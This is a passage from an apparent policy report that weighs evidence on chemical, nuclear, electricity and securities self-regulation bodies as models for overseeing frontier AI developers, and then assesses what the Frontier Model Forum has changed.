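The exact size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Members' pollution per employee looked about 20% higher than other plants' before the correction for self-selection, and the gap was 3–5% afterwards. The correction also assumes that a company does not apply what it learns at one plant to another, which a well-run company might do. Neither version shows that members reduced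 their pollution by much.

### Riskier plants and the accident record

A simple comparison of accident rates at the same companies can be misleading. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. Plants in Responsible Care had 1.59 of these a year per 100 plants and other plants had 1.12, so on these figures alone, membership appears to make a plant more dangerous.

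However, members tended to own larger plants in more polluting parts of the industry. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran corrected for this and for differences they could not observe, again using environmental rules that made joining cheaper for some firms. They estimated that members' plants would have 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme and 1.32 with it. The published version, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), reports this as a fall of 69.3%, based on 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001.

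The programme plausibly prevented some accidents, but probably not that many. The data include only 304 accidents, and the result is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. The effect on fatal accidents was not significant even at that level. The estimates are also hard to reconcile. The estimated fall was 5.75 per 100 plants for accidents linked to chemical processes or to violations of the programme's codes, but only 2.99 for all accidents, which include these. Both figures could be right only if other kinds of accident had become much more common.

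Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30% of the members' actual accident rate. This estimate is more believable, although matching can account only for differences that the researchers could observe.

Any benefit may also have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly its early members, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

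Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a sensible explanation for why the programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs, and managers can prevent some accidents just by paying more attention. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment and may earn the company nothing. If they are right, the programme worked where members already had their own good reasons to improve.

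### Outside audits

In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 Responsible Care facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the group repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

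ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is the usual example of a scheme that does better. A certified facility has to review its environmental practices, make a plan to improve them and assign responsibility for carrying it out. Outside auditors then check this management system every year. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

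Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 US facilities, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of clean-air rules. Before adjustment, certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. They then modelled which facilities would seek certification, and controlled for each one's earlier compliance, inspections and size. On this estimate, certification reduced the time in breach by about seven percentage points, or about 25 days a year.

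Most of that benefit therefore comes from the statistical correction, as it did with accidents. The correction is reasonable because facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, but the result then depends on how well the model describes the decision to join. Potoski and Prakash also conjecture, but do not show, that the audits were responsible. Every certified facility had both a new management system and an auditor, so the data cannot be used to separate their effects.

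Responsible Care later provided a better test, when it began in 2005 to require members to get outside certification and renew it every three years. Researchers could compare the change at members' plants with the change at other plants over the same period, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between the two groups. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

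These results are evidence against the idea that audits can fix a weak voluntary scheme, but they don't prove that the audits were useless. The association approved the requirement in 2002, so some members may have improved before it took effect, which would make the later change look smaller. In addition, the certifiers examined management practices, and a company can have an orderly system for managing its emissions without reducing them.

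That may help to explain the better result for ISO 14001. A facility could breach the clean-air rules by neglecting the procedures in its permit, and a good management system should catch such mistakes without the facility having to pay for a cleaner production process. However, Prakash and Potoski later found in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that certified facilities also polluted less on average, so better procedures are probably not the whole explanation.

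Google's early audits, which would hold a developer only to its own safety framework, have a similar weakness. The experience of Responsible Care suggests that such audits would be more likely to improve record-keeping than to make a developer delay a release.

### Expulsion and who chooses to join

A credible threat of expulsion could help before anyone is expelled, because a firm that doesn't intend to follow the rules would have less reason to join. Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested this by comparing four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting the worst polluters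 had a history of expelling members who broke the rules.

Lenox rightly presents the link with expulsion as speculation, because there were thousands of firms but only four programmes, which also differed in their industries and rules. An industry whose leading firms were already clean might find it easier both to attract clean members and to expel a dirty one. The comparison also covers only who joined, not whether members improved afterwards. A programme made up of clean firms may help customers decide whom to trust even if it doesn't change how its members behave.

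Industries that adopt self-regulatory programmes also differ from those that don't. Nash observes that US trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. A programme's poor results may therefore partly reflect how difficult its industry was to begin with.

### How far the differences between schemes explain the results

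| Scheme and period | Who checked | Outcome | Estimated effect | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care, 1988–2001 | Members, with peer reviews from 1996 | Toxic pollution | Membership raised it by 15.9% | Gamper-Rabindran and Finger |
| Responsible Care, 1988–2001 | Members, with peer reviews from 1996 | Accidents | Membership prevented 0.66 to 2.99 a year per 100 plants | Finger and Gamper-Rabindran |
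| Responsible Care, after 2005 | Outside certifiers | Toxic emissions | Certification had no detectable effect | Vidovic and colleagues |
| Responsible Care, after 2005 | Outside certifiers | Accidents | Certification had no detectable effect | Li and colleagues |
| ISO 14001, 2000–2001 | Outside auditors | Time in breach of clean-air rules | Certification reduced it by about 25 days a year | Potoski and Prakash |

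Responsible Care did not improve after it introduced audits in 2005, and its members had fewer accidents than non-members even before then. The idea that firms do what is cheap and in their own interest fits these results at least as well as the idea that audits are decisive.

Studies of other schemes are inconclusive. In their survey of the research, Li and colleagues list four studies that found the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme reduced pollution and three that found it did not. The programme's rules were the same in all of them, so the disagreement must come from differences in data and method. Such differences could also explain some of the gap between Responsible Care and ISO 14001. The survey also includes a study that found members of a voluntary programme for ski resorts performed no better than other resorts.

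The effect of legal pressure is harder to isolate, because all the American firms in these samples were already subject to environmental and workplace law. Potoski and Prakash found that frequent government inspections and stricter state rules on hazardous air pollution made facilities more likely to seek certification. They do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if the law were weaker. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran likewise treat self-regulation as an addition to government regulation. These studies give some support for backing an AI oversight body with a government supervisor, but they cannot show how much regulation contributed to the schemes' results.

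The evidence for sanctions is therefore only suggestive. Responsible Care did not noticeably reduce pollution without sanctions, but no study here shows a programme changing its members' behaviour after adding a serious penalty.

### A dozen developers and no register of emissions

Even with data on thousands of plants, the chemical studies produced uncertain results. A dozen AI developers observed for ten years would provide 120 yearly records, while the accident study had 23,780. If the developers had serious accidents as often as the chemical plants did, they would have one or two in total over the decade.

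Even a large effect would be hard to detect. Suppose, using invented figures, that the developers would together have six serious accidents per decade on average without a coordinating body, and three with one. If the accidents are independent, there is about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer in a decade even if the body has no effect. A body could therefore easily halve the risk without leaving convincing statistical evidence that it had. If a catastrophe might happen once in 50 years, we would learn almost nothing from a decade without one.

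The developers might also all join at about the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this usually happens in concentrated industries and makes a programme's effect hard to identify. Responsible Care was easier to study because most chemical firms did not join.

AI also has no agreed measure of harm comparable to pounds of arsenic. Pollution is somewhat hard to measure too. When King and Lenox compared their toxicity weights with a set the EPA was developing, the pollution totals from the two sets had a correlation of only 0.43. But the law at least required every large facility to report what it released. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

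A public register of AI incidents would help, but it could make careful developers look worse. King and Lenox worried that Responsible Care's members might appear dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more accurately. An AI developer that monitors its models closely will find more attempts to evade safeguards than one that rarely looks. A register would need to record how closely each developer monitored its models, and preferably include checks by outsiders who used the same methods at every developer.

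Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation for the difference between accidents and pollution probably applies to AI better than any of the percentages do. A developer has strong reasons of its own to stop thieves from copying its model, so a coordinating body could plausibly help by spreading good security methods. Delaying a profitable release to reduce a small risk to the public is more like paying for cleaner equipment, where Responsible Care did worst.

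A new body would be easier to evaluate if researchers studied releases instead of companies, since one developer may release several models a year. Anthropic has suggested assigning evaluators to developers at random in high-stakes cases. If some evaluators were stricter than others, researchers could check whether developers assigned a strict one tested for longer or added more safeguards. One company's releases would not be fully independent of each other, and the comparison would measure precautions, not catastrophes prevented. But it would avoid the main problem in the chemical studies, because developers would not choose which group they were in.

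## The histories of nuclear, electricity and securities oversight bodies

A dozen firms are too few for much statistical analysis, but the history of a single oversight body can show how it gained power over companies that kept their own managers, budgets and equipment. Three American bodies, which oversee nuclear power plants, the electricity grid and brokerage firms respectively, have decades of such history.

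### Nuclear plants inspected by their peers

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December the nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A presidential commission had told them to police themselves, and they hoped to avoid stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. They also feared that another accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, based on well over a hundred interviews, describes how poor safety practices were before the accident and how INPO became a powerful force for change.

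INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Around 2010, a typical team had about 20 people and spent two weeks on site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Engineers who run similar equipment elsewhere are likely to know where people take shortcuts. The team watched staff at work and in simulator exercises, and compared the plant with standards that often went beyond legal requirements.

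INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. In a private room at a yearly conference, INPO's president read out every plant's grade to the utilities' chief executives. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

The public does not see the grades. In 1985 an industry-commissioned review recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the utilities refused. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025) justifies the secrecy by saying that utility staff speak frankly only if they can rely on inspectors to keep the information private. This is plausible, but the secrecy leaves outsiders dependent on INPO's own account of how well INPO works.

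A poor grade also raises a plant's insurance costs. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own, covers damage to their own plants and uses INPO's evaluations to charge better-rated plants less. INPO can also suspend a member that ignores it, and INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) warns that suspension would limit a utility's ability to obtain insurance. INPO had never needed to suspend a member. The federal scheme for harm to the public creates no such incentive because, as Trout notes, it charges essentially flat rates.

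Member dues provide most of INPO's budget of about $110 million. It has about 375 staff, and about a third of its technical staff are on loan. INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. They return to their own plants having seen how others work, so the inspections also train the industry. INPO matches industry salaries, which helps it recruit people who understand reactors as well as the operators do.

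Each utility still runs its own plants, and the NRC can still order it to stop. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the utility first. If the utility has not reported the breach, INPO makes sure the NRC learns of it.

### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation owes a lot to its dispute with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded to the NRC a letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, had traced the whole dispute for a committee of its directors.

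INPO inspectors reported declining performance in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5, and Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He also met the company's two top executives privately and sent a team to check on progress. In November 1986 INPO improved the grade to 4 because some areas had improved. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift.

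The decisive information came from six General Electric engineers, not from an INPO inspection. The company had hired them to make the operators more professional, and they went to the NRC after complaining to its managers without success. In later interviews, some witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others described video games and rubber-band fights.

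Peer pressure had failed for more than two years, and INPO had raised the grade less than five months before the shutdown. The NRC had done little better. Its chairman had met the chief executive in November 1986 to express concern.

INPO became more effective once the plant was idle. The company blamed the operators, while INPO and a panel of executives from other utilities insisted that senior management was at fault. In December 1987, eight months into the crisis, the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and argued that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. After a long conversation, the officer let one INPO manager read the records at the company's headquarters.

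In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and said that nobody at corporate level seemed to have been held accountable. He asked the company to send the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988 and the chief executive retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, links both departures to INPO's criticism in its chronology of the plant.

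INPO therefore helped to remove the leaders of a company it did not control, but it did so while the NRC was keeping the plant closed. A company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million, far more than the $1.25 million fine the NRC proposed in August 1988. Losses that large gave the directors good reason to take Pate's letter seriously.

The regulator's independence was also in doubt. In a letter from the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988), Commissioner Joseph Rhodes asked the NRC to disclose its contacts with the company. He pointed out that the NRC's chairman, two of the company's executives and its newest director were all former admirals in the nuclear navy, and he wondered whether the fines were meant to clear the way for a quick restart. The restart was not quick, since the plant stayed shut until April 1989, but his concern about independence would also apply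 to AI, where most of the qualified testers have worked at the same few companies.

### Better performance, with several possible causes

According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. By the end of 2024 the median output was above 93%.

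These improvements made the utilities a lot of money. A 1,000-megawatt reactor whose output rises from 63% to 91% of capacity produces about 2.5 million more megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $100 million a year at an assumed price of $40 each. INPO's budget is a little over $1 million per reactor. An INPO executive told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Much of what INPO asks for is therefore in the utilities' own interest, as accident prevention seems to have been for the chemical companies in Responsible Care.

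It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. The starting figures are unusually bad because many plants were out of service in the early 1980s for modifications that the NRC had ordered after the accident. Camacho mentions 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns, but such an estimate depends on separating INPO's work from everything else that changed after 1979.

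INPO also missed a serious problem. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel. The GAO, Congress's audit office, called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The plant had belonged to INPO the whole time the damage was developing. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to review relevant experience adequately, though circulating such experience was one of INPO's main jobs. INPO then issued recommendations, which it says every US plant carried out.

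The next test for INPO is whether reactor companies founded since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident will join. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's programme for suppliers. Three others said they might join INPO's programmes but would not commit, and one of these, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. Many of the new developers are still years away from generating electricity. If they later stay out, they could free-ride on the established utilities' caution, and an accident at one of them could still harm all the other companies.

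INPO's apparent success has become an argument for less government oversight. The NRC plans to reduce its inspections, and its chairman justifies this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. NRC staff have proposed changes in response to a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 90 of 95 reactors in the top performance category. But Peach Bottom suggests that INPO relies on a regulator able and willing to close a plant.

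### Electricity standards that became law

Utilities founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-east left about 30 million people without power. Because utilities' lines are connected, one company's failure can spread to its neighbours within minutes. NERC wrote standards for running the grid safely, but it could not fine a company that ignored them.

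On 14 August 2003 several high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed. The alarm software in its control room had failed, so the operators did not realise how many lines they had lost. The failures spread and cut power to about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. A joint US and Canadian investigation found that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards. Its first recommendation was to make such standards mandatory, which NERC had already been asking Congress to do.

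In July 2005 Congress passed a law to make electricity reliability standards mandatory, and the president signed it in August. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC as the national reliability organisation in July 2006, and the first 83 standards became binding on 18 June 2007. Violations could be fined up to $1 million a day, a limit that inflation adjustments have since raised to more than $1.5 million. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the year before. In 2019 another utility, unnamed in the published notice, settled 127 security violations for $10 million.

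NERC's authority changed much more than its expertise did. It had employed grid engineers and written rules for decades, but companies now had to follow those rules, keep evidence of compliance, and correct any violations. Companies report most violations themselves, partly because NERC is more lenient with those that come forward. Charges passed on to customers through electricity bills now fund NERC's budget of more than $100 million a year, and independent trustees govern it. The companies still decide what to build, because the law does not let NERC or FERC order new power stations or transmission lines.

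FERC can also make NERC move quickly. In April 2013, gunmen damaged a large substation in California. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and NERC submitted one in May. Thomas's AI supervisor would have the same power.

The grid has had no blackout as large as that of 2003 since the standards became binding, but this is weak evidence that they work. The blackouts of 1965 and 2003 were 38 years apart. If blackouts of that size happen at random about once every 38 years, there is a roughly 60% chance of none between mid-2007 and the end of 2026 even if the standards do nothing. Grid operators also have better sensors than in 2003, and the mix of power stations has changed. The standards did not prevent a smaller cascade in 2011, which cut power to about 2.7 million customers in the south-west, including all of San Diego.

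The Texas power grid's record in cold weather is a better comparison. In February 2011, power stations froze and the grid operator had to impose blackouts. Investigators recommended protecting equipment against the cold, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021, many power stations froze again, more than 4 million homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. A binding national standard took effect in April 2023. Texas had no such blackouts during a severe cold spell in January 2024.

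The companies had seen the danger in 2011 and shared a grid, yet many did not act on the guidance. This seems to be good evidence that voluntary guidance was too weak. The evidence that the binding standard worked is less clear, because Texas had meanwhile imposed its own rules and the cold in 2024 was less extreme than in 2021.

### Brokerage firms that cannot leave

FINRA's authority grew gradually over 70 years. When Congress began regulating stock exchanges in 1934, it left them to govern themselves under SEC supervision. Frazier's Cato Institute post recalls that William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door in the hope of never using it. In 1938 Congress extended self-regulation to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

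In 1975, Congress strengthened the SEC's control over the private bodies by requiring it to approve or review more of their rules and penalties. Brokers could stay out of NASD and answer to the SEC directly until 1983, when Congress made membership compulsory for almost all of them. FINRA was formed in 2007, when NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

Government supervision did not prevent capture. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market that NASD then owned, hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The SEC, which supervised NASD, intervened only after outsiders had exposed the problem. In 1996 it concluded that NASD had failed to act on signs of misconduct and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The SEC's intervention led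 NASD to commit $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement, separate its regulatory work from the market, and give public members more seats on its board.

FINRA now has about 4,000 staff, and in recent years its fines have usually totalled between $50 million and $100 million a year. It has expelled only a handful of firms each year but barred many more individuals. Expulsion puts a brokerage out of business, but FINRA seems very unlikely to use it against one of the largest banks.

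Big firms may be able to afford the fines. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, who said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA's largest penalty, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, came to about $70 million, including compensation for customers. That was roughly 7% of the company's revenue in the previous year, a substantial sum but too little to threaten the business.

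Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it, and whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at major firms. Kahn's most specific example is that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it is not neutral, but FINRA's failure to label a single firm still suggests reluctance.

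FINRA and NASD also missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Bernard Madoff ran a member firm for decades and had been chairman of Nasdaq. His scheme, which collapsed in December 2008, cost investors more than $17 billion. Allen Stanford's sale of fraudulent certificates of deposit cost investors about $7 billion, and NASD had received warnings about it starting in 2003. FINRA admitted in a 2009 review that it had missed opportunities. However, the law had not given it authority over Madoff's investment-advisory business, and the SEC had also missed his fraud despite several detailed complaints.

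FINRA has clearly changed what brokers do. They must pass examinations, keep records and disclose complaints in a public database, and inspectors check that they comply. It is harder to know whether investors lose less money to fraud as a result, because the United States has no comparable brokerage market without such a body. Compulsory membership gives FINRA authority over everyone in the business, but does not ensure that FINRA will use that authority against the strongest firms.

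### The conditions for AI developers

These histories suggest four conditions that help a body gain real authority. The table compares how far each industry meets them.

| | Nuclear plants | Electricity grid since 2007 | Brokerages | Frontier AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One firm's failure harms the others | Yes, through public opinion and regulation | Yes, physically and within minutes | Sometimes, but rivals can also gain customers | Probably after a catastrophe, less so after a small accident |
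| Inspectors have real access | Yes, though INPO had to argue for some records | Yes, by law | Yes, by law, with gaps in what it covers | No general legal right |
| A penalty matters | Shutdown, higher premiums and loss of insurance | Large daily fines | Expulsion, but fines may be small for large firms | A delayed release would matter, but no industry body can order one |
| The state is ready to act | Yes, although it plans fewer inspections | Yes, through FERC | Yes, though sometimes late | Sometimes, without a settled procedure |

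AI developers only partly share the nuclear industry's vulnerability to an accident at any one company. If one developer's model helped cause a catastrophe, governments would probably restrict all of them. After a smaller accident, however, customers might move to a rival. When utilities founded INPO, most of them sold power in separate territories, so they could tell one another how to prevent faults without losing many customers. AI developers sell to the same customers, and one that shares a method for making models more reliable may give up a commercial advantage.

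A company's willingness to accept oversight depends as much on how much risk its managers believe it faces as on the real risk. The older utilities had watched Three Mile Island damage companies that had nothing to do with it. The new reactor companies face much the same danger but seem less convinced that they need INPO, perhaps because they have never gone through such an accident. An AI developer whose managers think only a careless rival could cause a disaster would have little reason to accept inspections itself.

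Access is a bigger gap. INPO's teams spend time with the people who run the plant, and even they didn't discover how often operators at Peach Bottom slept on duty. An AI examiner who only reads documents or tests a finished model would be less likely to notice that engineers routinely ignored a warning. Developers could give examiners similar access by contract, but Peach Bottom suggests the contract should cover internal investigations, since a company in trouble has the most reason to keep those private.

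Penalties would be easier to design. A new model earns much of its money before rivals catch up, so delaying its release by a month or two could cost a developer more than any fine that FINRA has imposed. An insurer could add pressure, as it does for nuclear plants, if large policies for AI catastrophes existed. Until they do, a voluntary body could do little to a careless developer beyond damaging its reputation.

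The US government has shown that it will restrict frontier models, but developers cannot easily predict when. A utility knows which licence conditions it has to meet to keep a reactor running, whereas an AI developer could pass every test set by an industry body and still face a restriction on grounds nobody had told it about. The developer might then put more effort into its relations with the White House than into the tests.

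### Cases chosen because they lasted

People study these bodies because they survived, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing lessons from them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that draws on the regulation of nuclear power and other high-risk industries as "quite optimistic" about adapting proven frameworks to AI. Writers who start with successful bodies will find conditions that those bodies share, but some failed ones may have met the same conditions.

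Failures of oversight get less attention than successes. In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks rely heavily on their own risk assessments. Bear Stearns, a participant, collapsed in March 2008, and the SEC's chairman ended the programme that September, calling it fundamentally flawed. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the oil industry created a safety centre that people sometimes compare to INPO, but it put the centre inside its own trade association.

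Coal ash storage is a closer comparison with INPO. Electric utilities had opposed federal rules for storing this toxic waste and drew up a voluntary plan instead. In December 2008 a Tennessee Valley Authority storage dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. The Authority was also a member of INPO and so accepted intrusive inspections at its nuclear plants. It thus worked under two kinds of industry self-regulation, and only the nuclear kind had a strong federal regulator behind it. The coal plan also lacked an inspection body like INPO, so the comparison can't isolate the regulator's effect.

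Comparisons over time within one industry are less prone to selection bias. NERC oversaw many of the same companies and wrote many of the same rules before and after 2007, and the main difference was that the rules became binding. INPO made similar criticisms of Peach Bottom before and after the shutdown, but the executives left only afterwards. Both cases suggest that expertise and peer pressure were too weak without government backing, though a blackout or shutdown also changes what managers are willing to do, whoever oversees them.

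All three industries accepted stronger oversight only after serious harm. INPO followed Three Mile Island, binding electricity standards followed the 2003 blackout, and securities regulation followed the stock market crash of 1929. Some of the later improvement may have come from the shock itself, and would then have happened even under a weaker body. A coordinating body founded before a comparable AI disaster would have to persuade developers to accept inspections and penalties without that shock.

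## What AI industry bodies and joint pledges have changed

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, without waiting for a disaster. It has had six members since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six also signed joint pledges at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. No law required them to join or sign, so the results are a fair indication of what developers will do together voluntarily.

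### A board of members' staff

The Forum is a non-profit with a policy against lobbying, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board. The six directors listed in Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* include Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. These directors can speak for their companies, but most of them probably don't decide when to release a model. Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, from the Forum's launch, promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but the Forum's current description of its governance does not mention one.

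Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company that wants to join to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, publishes guidelines for reducing their risks, and has a review process that may delay or suspend a release. The company must also support the Forum financially for at least three years. These criteria give the Forum some influence over applicants, but they include no procedure for checking a company after it joins and no penalty for one that stops meeting them.

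### Shared terms and shared jailbreaks

Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports that the Forum had published by the end of July 2026. Many of them define terms or describe how the Forum's members work. One brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a developer should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. Another describes an emerging agreement on how capable a model must be in biology before it needs further tests or stronger safeguards.

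Safety frameworks are documents in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Forum seems to have written up a practice that some of its members had already started, although it credits itself with a key role in pioneering these frameworks. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, a month before the Forum announced its first executive director. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Forum issued its first brief on the subject in November 2024. The Forum's write-up may still have helped Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, whose frameworks came later.

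The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is more original. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all the members signed it in March 2025. It covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), attempts to steal or tamper with models, and newly discovered abilities that could cause large-scale harm. If OpenAI found a prompt that made its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it could pass the prompt to Anthropic, which could check whether Claude had the same weakness. Anthropic could use the prompt only for safety and security work, under the terms in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum designed the arrangement to comply with antitrust law.

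The Frontier Model Forum reported in a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May it said that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies. This is probably the Forum's best claim to have changed what developers do, but it has not said how many exchanges took place or given an example of a safeguard that changed because of one. Publishing a working jailbreak would be irresponsible, but the Forum could responsibly publish the number of jailbreaks that members had fixed, which would let outsiders judge how much the channel is used.

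The best-documented use of the channel also protects the members' business. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies share information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on their models' outputs without permission. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that such copying transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Stopping it therefore benefits safety, but the members would have wanted to stop it anyway, so this case resembles the chemical industry's success with accidents more than its failure with pollution.

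### Three million dollars a year

The Forum's revenue was about $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It spent only $1.03 million in 2024, about half of what it received, according to Siviq, a database of tax filings. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so the 2025 revenue would pay for three. INPO's budget is more than 30 times as large. The members' fees are so small compared with the cost of training a frontier model that they can't have diverted much money from anything else.

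More money has gone through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the four founding companies set up in late 2023 with philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. Its first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and its second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund until the institute announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum then took over. For comparison, ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* records that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024 alone.

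Even small grants can be useful when they pay for a shared test. The fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, some with laboratory photographs, that measures whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Anthropic and xAI have both reported results on it, though xAI does not belong to the Forum. Another grant paid for a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. The grants provided real resources, although the researchers might have found the money elsewhere.

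### Nothing to refuse

The Forum's published documents give it no power to delay a model, demand records or fine a member. It could reject an applicant, but that developer could still sell its models to anyone. In 2026 three of the six members began planning a separate standards authority, which suggests they do not expect the Forum to take on this role.

The Partnership on AI, an older body, has a broader membership than the Forum. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 and invited universities, news organisations and campaign groups to join. It wrote guidance on topics such as documenting models and labelling synthetic media, and it launched a public database of AI incidents. The wider membership did not give it more authority over companies. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020, writing that the partnership had not changed the attitudes of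 its corporate members. Baidu, its first Chinese member, left the same year. The Forum's smaller membership makes it easier to exchange secrets, but it includes no critics who could resign in protest.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

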